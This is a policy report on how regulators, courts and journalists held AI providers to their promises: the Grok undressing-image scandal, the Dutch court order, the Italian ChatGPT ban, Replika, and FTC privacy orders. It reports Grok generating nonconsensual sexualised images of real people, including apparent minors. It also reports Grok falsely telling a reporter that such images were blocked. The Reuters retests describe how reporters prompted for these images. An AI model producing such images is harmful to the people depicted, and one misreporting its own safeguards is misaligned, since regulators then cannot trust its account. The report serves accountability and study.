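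A sample like this gives a share but no total. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with at least 200,000 in the newspaper's estimate. The estimates are reasonably close, given that they cover different days and that what counts as sexualised is partly subjective.

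### Restrictions under pressure

X restricted Grok in steps while governments were opening cases. The dates below come mainly from AI Forensics.

| January 2026 | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 January | France opened an investigation, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom asked X to explain, and the European Commission told X to keep its records on Grok | Elon Musk warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content |
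| 9–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation | X limited image generation to paying subscribers |
| 14–16 January | California opened an investigation and sent a cease-and-desist letter | X announced technical measures against undressing real people |
| 20–26 January | The Commission opened an investigation of X | xAI added the safeguards it later relied on in court |

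AI Forensics criticized the subscriber rule, saying X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Limiting the tool to subscribers would cut the number of images but would not obviously change what they showed, so X had probably started filtering before it announced the technical measures. Or paying users may have been more careful because X held their payment details.

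Governments in Asia went furthest, blocking Grok altogether. Indonesia and Malaysia did so over the weekend before 12 January, according to PoliticsHome, and the Philippines followed. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X's mid-January announcement, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The Philippines accepted a commitment to address its child safety concerns, and Malaysia accepted X's added safeguards. Indonesia restored access conditionally at the start of February, after X sent it a list of measures.

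Ofcom (2026) called the announcement "a welcome development" within a day but kept its investigation open. The Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully.

### The Reuters retests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok between 14 and 16 January, as X was announcing its measures. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The photos went with invented scenarios in which the people shown had not consented. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced none.

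Grok returned sexualised images for 45 of the 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. Across the tests, only seven of Grok's responses described a request as inappropriate. Other failed requests produced no response, an error message or a picture of somebody else, so the reporters could not always tell whether a safeguard had worked.

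Reuters then asked X and xAI for comment. Five days later, on 27–28 January, its reporters made 43 more requests, 29 of which (67%) produced sexualised images. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February, too late to influence the governments that had already lifted their blocks.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes in policy or chance. If the requests were independent, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%, the reporters would have needed roughly 140 requests in each round. However, the requests were not independent, because the same few people wrote them and some continued an earlier conversation.

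The Reuters reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to three of Grok's competitors, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. xAI later argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). No provider can stop all abuse, but these competitors evidently could stop the straightforward kind that Reuters tried.

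Still, X had kept part of its promise. It had announced a block on sexualised images in Grok's public posts, and Reuters found that the public account now produced fewer of them. The wider restrictions applied only in unspecified places "where such content is illegal".

### Grok on X and Grok elsewhere

People can also use Grok through its own website and app, which include an image and video generator called Grok Imagine. xAI added a "spicy" mode for adult content there in August 2025. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted politicians. Some depicted people who appeared to be minors, and the group reported that content to French authorities. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics' summary of the findings, describes the images available through the website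 and app as far more explicit than those on X.

That sample is not directly comparable with the group's figures for X, because an outside researcher can read only the conversations that users have made accessible, and these may not be typical. Much of the content may also have shown invented adults rather than real people who had been digitally undressed. But the finding shows that testing the public account alone would have made the fix look much more complete than it was.

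A single test can also make a fix look more effective than it is. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image once, on 20 January, and got none. Grok's reply claimed that xAI had blocked such images and that nobody could reliably produce them any more. But a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is just generated text. The Reuters reporters got dozens of sexualised images from Grok the following week.

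In April, X's safety account responded to an NBC report about new deepfakes by saying that the company strictly prohibited using its tools to undress real people. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported finding explicit images and videos on Grok's website. After WIRED contacted the companies, the material became unavailable, and X removed posts that linked to it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) notes that critics blamed xAI's permissive approach to adult content. Deleting the examples a journalist has found is quick, but it reveals little about how many others remain. WIRED's search also cannot show that the safeguards on new images had failed, because a site can still host images made before the safeguards existed.

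None of these tests measures how often ordinary users could still get such images. Measuring that would require a fixed set of requests, comparable accounts in several countries, and repeated rounds before and after each change. Ofcom is better placed to do this than a newsroom. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it planned a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled. It is unclear what the audit found about Grok's images.

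Small tests are much better at disproving a flat denial, since one counterexample is enough.

### The Dutch order

Offlimits, a Dutch centre that works against online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February it formally demanded that xAI and X stop offering the undressing function. Then it and a victims' fund took both companies to court. At the hearing on 12 March, xAI's lawyers said the company had had strict safeguards in place since 20 January. They denied that Grok still allowed intimate images of people who had not consented.

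Offlimits had tested the claim on 9 March, the day the companies sent it the same denial in writing. It generated a sexualised video of a real person from one uploaded photo, and nothing in the process checked for consent. The judge found that this raised reasonable doubt about the companies' assurances, regardless of how often such requests succeeded. The court also noted that xAI contradicted itself on child abuse material by claiming both that generating it was now impossible and that nobody could completely guarantee this.

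On 26 March the Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing images that undress people without their explicit consent, and to stop producing child sexual abuse material. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continue. Jahangir calls this the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content. xAI had argued that the users who wrote the requests were responsible, but the court held that the company controlling the tool was the right one to prevent unlawful output.

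The order's reach is disputed. A lawyer for Offlimits said the companies would have to withdraw the function everywhere. The court's summary, in Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), is narrower and refers to images of people living in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there. But a provider cannot easily tell from a photo where somebody lives, so the safest way to obey may be to change the product for everyone.

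The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to IRIS Merlin. It is unclear whether either company has appealed or paid anything.

The companies must also explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. Offlimits, an outside group, can thus test the product, go to court and receive the compliance report, which is much of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public-interest groups in enforcement. X's January announcement gave nobody such a right, and unlike the 2024 undertaking on training data, it did not bind X before a court.

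### What the regulators could reach

Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images made on Grok's separate website and app. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that an image a chatbot makes for one user generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X stopped illegal images from spreading on its platform, but not whether xAI should have let people make them. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

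AI Forensics sees the same gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to X as a very large platform but did not cover Grok's own site and app. It warns that a company under pressure can fix the regulated service and leave the same capability available elsewhere. The January results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which xAI wanted to keep selling adult content and acted first where the public could see the damage. Both factors probably played a part, and a law that also covered the site and app would have removed at least the first.

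In October Ofcom narrowed its case further and stopped pursuing the duties that concern children's safety. It had found that some pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved they were adults. The problem arose only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X changed its systems immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) makes no finding on the children's safety duties and says that Ofcom may return to them.

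In this small bargain, X changed its age gate to fix a defect, and Ofcom dropped part of its investigation, which freed staff for the main question of illegal content. The trade was sensible if the fix works, but changing an age gate does not show whether X had properly assessed the risks to children, which Ofcom had also been examining.

xAI separately blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the Grok app, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. So a regulator with limited powers over the app may have got a change there anyway, although one restricted to its own country.

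### Where the cases stand

| Authority or claimant | What the case concerns | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X's duties on illegal content and complaints | Open on 14 October 2026, with no provisional decision and another update due by the end of the year |
| ICO | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, with proper safeguards | Opened on 3 February; xAI's place in the ICO's supervision programme was still on hold in October |
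| Irish Data Protection Commission | Compliance with the GDPR | Opened in February and still open in late March |
| European Commission | X's duty to assess and reduce risks under the Digital Services Act | Opened on 26 January; undecided on 3 December |
| US states | Intimate images made without consent | California's investigation was under way in early February, and 35 attorneys general had written to xAI |
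| US claimants | Harm from the images | Three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore sued in March |
| Offlimits | Undressing images and child abuse material | Won a court order on 26 March |

The Dutch case, brought by a private group, was the only European proceeding that had produced a binding order. The regulators' cases may still lead to much larger penalties. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked. But eleven months after the images spread, X had not paid a penalty in any of the regulators' cases, which gives a provider little reason to test its next image tool before launch.

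The European Commission's case depends on which risks X assessed beforehand. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system and so belonged in the reports. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their risk assessments. A fix announced after a scandal cannot replace such an assessment, because it deals only with the harm people have already noticed.

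### X's promises on hate and terrorist posts

While the Grok investigation continued, X made a separate bargain with Ofcom. It was more specific than the January announcement and included figures that X must report. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted public commitments from X on suspected terrorist content and illegal hate speech that people in Britain report through a dedicated tool:

- X will review these reports within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
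- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will work with expert groups that had complained of not knowing whether X received or acted on their reports.
- It will block British access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist posts if it decides that banned terrorist organisations run them.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

The time limits cover reviewing posts, not removing them. X could look at a post within an hour, wrongly decide that it was legal, and still meet the target. Good Law Project, a campaign group whose complaint preceded Ofcom's work, overstated the commitment when it said X had promised to remove posts within those times. The group credits the threat of fines and a formal investigation for X's change of position.

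The averages also allow long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in six hours, it could average more than five days on the other 15%, which may well be the hardest cases, and still meet both targets.

X's first quarterly report, which Ofcom discussed on 14 October, showed that the company had met the agreed times. Ofcom saw some improvement compared with evidence from earlier in the year and planned to check the company's figures with its own tests. But it still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal posts, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico adds that Ofcom had received mixed feedback on whether X was keeping up its work with outside experts. X had done best on the promise with a numerical target, as Edelman's account of compliance in form would predict, though one quarter is too short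 to judge by.

The arrangement still improves on the January promise about images in one important way, because X has to keep supplying data. This let Ofcom find a weakness five months later that a single report at the start would have missed. Ofcom's own tests will matter more as the year goes on, because X volunteered these figures but is resisting requests for some others. Earlier that month, X, Meta and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data under the Online Safety Act, and X called them "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

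### The EU's ban on undressing tools

An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament had adopted its position in favour of the ban on the same day as the Dutch judgment. Under the amended AI Act, a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

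The ban makes what one company had promised a legal duty for all providers. It applies to the AI system, so a provider can no longer avoid the rules by moving a function from a social network to a separate app. It also requires safeguards before the product reaches the market, whereas X and xAI added most of theirs after the images had spread.

The ban's effect still depends on enforcement. In its first days, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites remained accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Their operators have less to lose than X, which has advertisers, subscribers and a European subsidiary. The Commission has turned to companies that are easier to hold to account, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake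 apps takes effect* (2026).

Vergnolle doubts that new rules were the best response, since the Commission had not finished enforcing its existing rules against X. The objection is persuasive for Grok on X, but much less so for standalone apps that the Digital Services Act did not cover. The new law still leaves regulators and providers something to negotiate, because it requires "adequate" safeguards and no safeguard stops every abuse. To decide what counts as adequate, an authority could start with Reuters's comparison and ask why a request that three other chatbots declined still produces an image.

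## Natural experiments: what bans did to users and firms

The tests of Grok examined a product after its provider had promised a fix. Other researchers have studied people who lose a service while a regulator and a provider negotiate, or find it changed afterwards. Their best-known work concerns Italy's ChatGPT ban and Replika's removal of erotic role-play, both in early 2023.

### How a ban becomes an experiment

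A chatbot's effect on its users is normally hard to measure because they chose to use it. Programmers who rely on ChatGPT may differ from those who don't in skill, age or employer. A sudden national ban removes that choice. At the end of March 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT while Austrians kept it, for reasons unrelated to how well either group worked. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the press had not warned of the ban, so firms and investors had no time to prepare.

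Researchers then compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers finish 100 tasks in the week before a ban and 96 in the week after, while Austrians go from 100 to 102. The Austrian figures suggest that the Italians would have reached 102 without the ban, so the estimated loss is 6 tasks rather than 4. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which nobody can observe directly.

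Several things could bias the comparison in the Italian case. Easter fell a week after the ban began, and trouble at European banks was moving share prices that spring. Investors may have expected the other European authorities investigating ChatGPT to ban it too, which would make their countries a poor comparison. Some Italians bypassed the block, which would reduce the measured effect of losing access. The ban also lasted only four weeks, too short to show how a country would adapt to losing the product.

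### Italian programmers

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publishes a record of each user's activity in public projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used these records to follow more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared activity on the last four working days before the ban with activity on the first four after it, excluding the Friday when it began.

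The study found no significant change in Italians' overall output, but they closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. On an average day, 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban lowered that share by about half a percentage point.

Less experienced programmers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, though the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of the code changes they proposed. The evidence for higher acceptance is stronger, since that result remains clearly significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested, while the rise in output is borderline. The study also measures experience only roughly, by whether someone opened their GitHub account before 2017.

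Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners were losing time to wrong answers they could not spot. They cite an analysis of ChatGPT's replies to 517 programming questions, which found that 52% were incorrect and that people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. In an appendix table, the less experienced Italians' estimated hours on GitHub rose by about 16%, so their gains may partly have come from working longer. AI models write code far better now than in 2023, so a ban today would probably harm programmers more.

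In an earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by people who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

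| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 8,000 | More than 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measures | Software releases | Any productive work, and the share of proposed changes that projects accepted |
| Main result | About 50% fewer releases by users with an organisation, for two working days | No significant overall change in output; a brief rise among less experienced users |

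The 2024 paper expressly replaces the 2023 one, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to the ban's effect. The two versions show how much a result from a few days of data can depend on which measure is used.

### Getting round the block

Both versions also test for evasion of the ban. A virtual private network, or VPN, can route a person's internet traffic through another country, so someone in Italy can appear to be in Austria. On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than it would have been without the ban, as estimated from other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week.

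Kreitmeir and Raschky found a smaller change in the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Connections through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, were about 9% higher than expected all week, while ordinary connections barely changed.

These figures are good evidence that Italians looked for ways around the ban, but weaker evidence of how many succeeded. The researchers had no daily data on VPN use, and people who open Tor may not be using it to visit ChatGPT. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so evasion was probably easier at home than in the office.

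Evading a ban undermines both the penalty on the provider and the protection of users' data. Someone in Milan who reached ChatGPT through a foreign IP address was still giving OpenAI the data that the order was meant to protect.

### Exposed firms and their investors

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how the ban affected publicly traded companies. To identify which ones stood to lose most, they mainly used a measure from earlier research that rated how far ChatGPT could perform or speed up the tasks in each occupation. When these ratings were averaged over the jobs in each industry, information companies and professional, scientific and technical services ranked near the top. Finance also scored high, but they left it out of their main analysis, partly because of the banking trouble.

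The researchers matched 228 Italian firms with 228 similar ones from the rest of the EU and Britain. During the ban, the exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. The results were similar when the researchers measured exposure by how often people searched for AI in the countries where a firm's shareholders lived, or by how many times the firm's disclosures mentioned AI. Smaller and younger Italian firms also did worse than larger and older ones, which the researchers take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping the smaller and younger firms compete. They found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

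Only about 4 points of the 9% in the main estimate come from exposed Italian firms falling behind other Italian firms. The rest comes from exposed firms elsewhere in Europe, which beat their less exposed neighbours by 4.7 points over the same weeks. This comparison is a legitimate use of the method, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assumption that Italian technology shares would otherwise have joined the European rise.

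The effect is also too large for lost work to explain. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing all its profit for a month would lower its value by about 0.6%. Investors must have been reacting to something more lasting, or to something other than the ban. The shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had shaken confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. They ruled out some other explanations by showing that the result held when they used only British firms for comparison, and that shares in exposed firms had not fallen in the same way in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt.

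Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so news about the company could not explain a difference between them. The analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The gap between the prices at which investors offered to buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a common sign that some traders know less than others.

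The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on analysts. It reports that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban, judging by software that detects machine-written text, and that their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-written, as one would expect if the loss of ChatGPT was the cause. The abstract no longer mentions the fall in share values.

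### Replika users after the loss of erotic role-play

In a 2024 working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and two colleagues studied how users reacted when Luka restricted erotic role-play, a change the Garante's order may have hastened. They analysed what users wrote on Reddit before and after the change, then ran experiments.

Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion more and value the new one less. In further experiments, users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to their best human friend and would mourn losing it more than losing various other products.

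The research has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), and now also covers OpenAI's launch of GPT-5. Ru's *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) discusses it alongside a newer study by Do and colleagues of 30 disruptions to companion services. According to Ru, the two studies indicate that such changes can lead to more negative posts, more talk of loss and a wish to have the old version back.

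This comparison is less controlled than the Italian one because Luka changed Replika for users in many countries at once, leaving no obvious group of unaffected users to compare them with. People who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached to it than most users, and some were angry about losing a feature they had paid for. But the experiments support the forum evidence, and it would be surprising if people who treated a chatbot as a partner felt nothing when it changed overnight.

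People can grieve for an AI companion that was bad for them, so their distress does not prove that keeping it would have been better. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes research suggesting that the relationship itself may do harm. A regulator could therefore be right to demand a change and still cause avoidable pain through the way the change is made. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect rules protecting vulnerable users to end more of these relationships, and write that no platform has deliberately designed for such endings.

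### Users' losses as bargaining pressure

When a ban hurts users, they put pressure on the regulator as well as the provider. Five days after the order against ChatGPT, Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, said he hoped people could use it again as soon as possible, because Italy would otherwise fall behind the rest of Europe. In *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from his university, WashU, Bertomeu said, "No one asked the Italian regulatory agency to ban ChatGPT". He wanted regulators to weigh costs and benefits first. That is reasonable for a permanent rule, but his study measured only some of the ban's costs and none of its privacy benefits, so it cannot show that the ban's costs outweighed its benefits.

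Pressure to restore a service quickly favours changes that a provider can make quickly, such as notices and web forms. If the later results on programmers are right, the Garante could have waited another week or two for the information campaign before lifting the ban, with little harm to at least that group of heavy users. The share-price study, if it holds up, suggests a different risk, that investors react to the uncertainty a ban creates and remain unsettled after it ends.

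When users can get around a ban, the provider keeps some of them, so the threat of a ban is weaker. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose this makes strict enforcement half a point less painful for the provider, whether it is complying or not. The weight it must put on the future to stay honest then rises from 0.67 to 0.8. The provider in the earlier example, with a weight of 0.77, would have kept its promises before but would now do better by alternating between compliance and evasion. Still, OpenAI offered to cooperate almost at once, just before VPN searches soared, so even a leaky ban can be enough to bring a company to cooperate if it wants to operate lawfully in the country.

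A forced feature change poses a different problem, because it may hurt the people the regulator meant to protect, such as Replika's emotionally fragile users. Luka later allowed erotic role-play only for existing users, which preserved their relationships with their chatbots and prevented new ones from forming on the same terms. A regulator could ask for that kind of transition from the start, with advance notice, except for children and for features too dangerous to leave in place.

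None of these studies measures whether the provider became safer. They cover bans' effects on code, share prices, forecasts and grief, which could be large or small regardless of how much the product had improved when it came back.

Researchers could use the same method to study safety. They could have compared what happened when they tried to sign up for ChatGPT as a 12-year-old in Italy and in Austria, before the ban and again six months after it. For Grok, they could compare the number of sexualised images of people in the countries that blocked it in January 2026 with the number in neighbouring countries that did not. Such a study would work best when a provider makes a fix in only one country. If the provider extends the fix everywhere, which is better for users, there is no comparison group.

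## Long-run evidence from privacy enforcement and other industries

AI providers made their first agreements with regulators in 2023, so nobody can yet know which promises will last a decade. American privacy enforcement has a longer record. The FTC put Twitter under a 20-year consent order in 2011 and Facebook under another in 2012, and both companies later paid to settle charges that they had violated their orders.

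The FTC relies on these orders because it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. A first settlement therefore costs a company fairly little when it signs, and its main effect is to make the next violation expensive.

### Facebook's first order

Under a 2012 FTC order, Facebook promised not to misrepresent how it shared and protected personal information, and to run a reasonable privacy programme. When it settled with Facebook again, the FTC (2019) said the company had removed a warning from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. The warning had told users that apps their friends used could receive their information, and the FTC said Facebook kept sharing that data after removing it.

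Facebook then launched tools called Privacy Shortcuts and Privacy Checkup. Even users who chose the strictest sharing settings in these tools had to find a separate page to keep their data from friends' apps. In April 2014 the company announced it would end this sharing, but it told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018. It also alleged that Facebook did not screen developers, and that its decisions about whether to punish them often depended on whether it profited from them. Facebook settled, so no court tested these allegations, but they describe what Edelman's work would predict, a company adding privacy controls while the practice they were supposed to control continued.

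The order also required an outside assessor to examine the privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy of its report obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018). By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of 87 million users. Facebook executives had learned of the misuse in December 2015, but CBS News could not tell from the report whether they had told PwC.

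PwC reached the opposite conclusion in its next assessment, which it gave Facebook in June 2019. It faulted the company's handling of privacy incidents, its staff training and its vetting of new products, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. But the FTC had announced more than a year earlier that it was reopening the case. PwC probably examined the company more closely once Congress and the press were scrutinizing it, although Facebook's controls may instead have worsened between the two assessments.

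### How an assessor can approve a failing programme

A month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Megan Gray explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) how an assessment under an FTC order could go wrong. She had inside knowledge from working at the FTC, but also an interest in the matter, because by then she worked at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google.

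Google and Facebook chose a form of review called attestation. The company's managers describe their privacy controls in writing and state that the controls work, and the assessor looks for evidence to support the statement. Gray found that this review can be circular, with the assessor certifying a programme as reasonable because management has called it reasonable. Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether the company had a written programme, employees to run it and a process for judging risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its staff.

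One security expert quoted by Gray compares this to a high jumper who designs the bar. Another says that an assessor, for example, checks that a company has a rule requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak one. The difference matters because most FTC privacy cases concern something the company overlooked or failed to disclose. Managers can't report a problem in their attestations if they missed it, and they have little reason to report one they are hiding.

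The wording of the orders made this worse. They required a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks, which Gray points out is less than requiring reasonable privacy. Snap's early risk assessments for My AI might well have passed such a review, since the documents existed and described safeguards.

### What the second Facebook order added

Facebook's 2019 penalty was $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before. The new 20-year order, which a court approved in 2020, fixed several of the weaknesses Gray had described. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what management says. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of the board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance and faces civil and criminal penalties for false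 certification. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and has 30 days from discovery to report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak. The Hill reported that privacy groups and politicians from both parties complained that it created a "paper trail" and left Facebook's business model alone. They were partly right, since most of the new duties concern who reviews a decision and who signs for it. A few change practices directly, such as the ban on targeting ads with phone numbers that users gave for security. Facebook also gained from the settlement, because the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled every claim that the company, its officers or its directors had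 broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019.

In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the newer order as well. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the agency proposed to stop Meta from using minors' data for advertising or algorithms, and to bar it from launching any new product until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. The launch ban would have been much stronger than anything in the first two orders, because Meta would have had to satisfy the assessor before earning money from a new product.

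Meta went to court, and in 2026 the two sides were still arguing about who may change the settlement. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) summarises the government's position that Meta signed knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders. Meta's lawyer told a judge in Washington that only the court has that power, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A regulator can therefore spend more than three years of a 20-year order trying to tighten it.

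### Twitter's two orders

Twitter's first FTC order, in 2011, followed break-ins by hackers. The company promised not to mislead users about how it protected their private information, and to run a security programme that outsiders would assess every two years. In 2013 it began asking users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts. Between 2014 and 2019 more than 140 million people supplied them, and Twitter also used them to target advertising, according to the FTC.

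The practice became public because Twitter disclosed it in October 2019. At least two assessments would have been due while it was going on. The assessors may never have looked at advertising, because the order was written with hackers in mind and the misuse came from Twitter's own staff. Similarly, if an AI provider's promise covers only one danger, outsiders could end up checking the wrong part of the company.

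| | Facebook | Twitter, now X |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 2012: no false claims about privacy, a privacy programme, outside assessments | 2011: no false claims about security or privacy, a security programme, outside assessments |
| Alleged breach | Giving apps the data of users' friends, whatever the friends' settings | Using security contact details for advertising |
| How it came out | The Cambridge Analytica scandal | The company's own disclosure |
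| Penalty | $5 billion | $150 million, or about $1 per affected user |
| Main additions in the second order | Board committee, personal certificates, independent testing, reviews of new products | No profit from the misused data, a privacy programme, reviews of new products, limits on staff access |

The first FTC orders against Facebook and Twitter failed to prevent long violations, but they gave the agency a way to impose penalties and stricter terms afterwards. There is no comparison company that never signed an order, so nobody can say whether Facebook or Twitter would have behaved worse without one.

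### Deleting the model

Some FTC orders require a company to destroy models as well as the data behind them. In 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission. It also paid a $1.5 million fine, which US children's privacy law allows for a first violation. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to deletion terms and a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

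These terms go further than X's 2024 undertaking, which does not appear to cover models already trained on the disputed posts. Deletion also requires less monitoring than a privacy programme, which the FTC has to oversee for 20 years. A company destroys a model once, and a later government can't restore it by cancelling the order.

It is hard to prove that every copy of a deleted model is gone, including later models built from it. Deletion would also cost more for a large general-purpose model, which is worth far more than Everalbum's models were. Such a model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and unlawful data may make up only a small share of its training data. No FTC deletion order is known to have covered a model of that size. The threat of one would give a regulator enormous bargaining power if providers believed it, but they may reasonably doubt that any regulator would carry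 it out.

### When the regulator wants to withdraw

X's obligations run until 2042, but on 15 May 2026 the company asked the FTC to cancel them or end them that year. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) rests partly on the claim that the Twitter of 2022 no longer exists. Elon Musk bought the company five months after the second order, and its chief privacy, security and compliance officers all resigned within two weeks of the takeover. Their departure shows how quickly the people behind a promise can leave, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the promise, since an order that binds the company and its successors is supposed to survive a change of staff.

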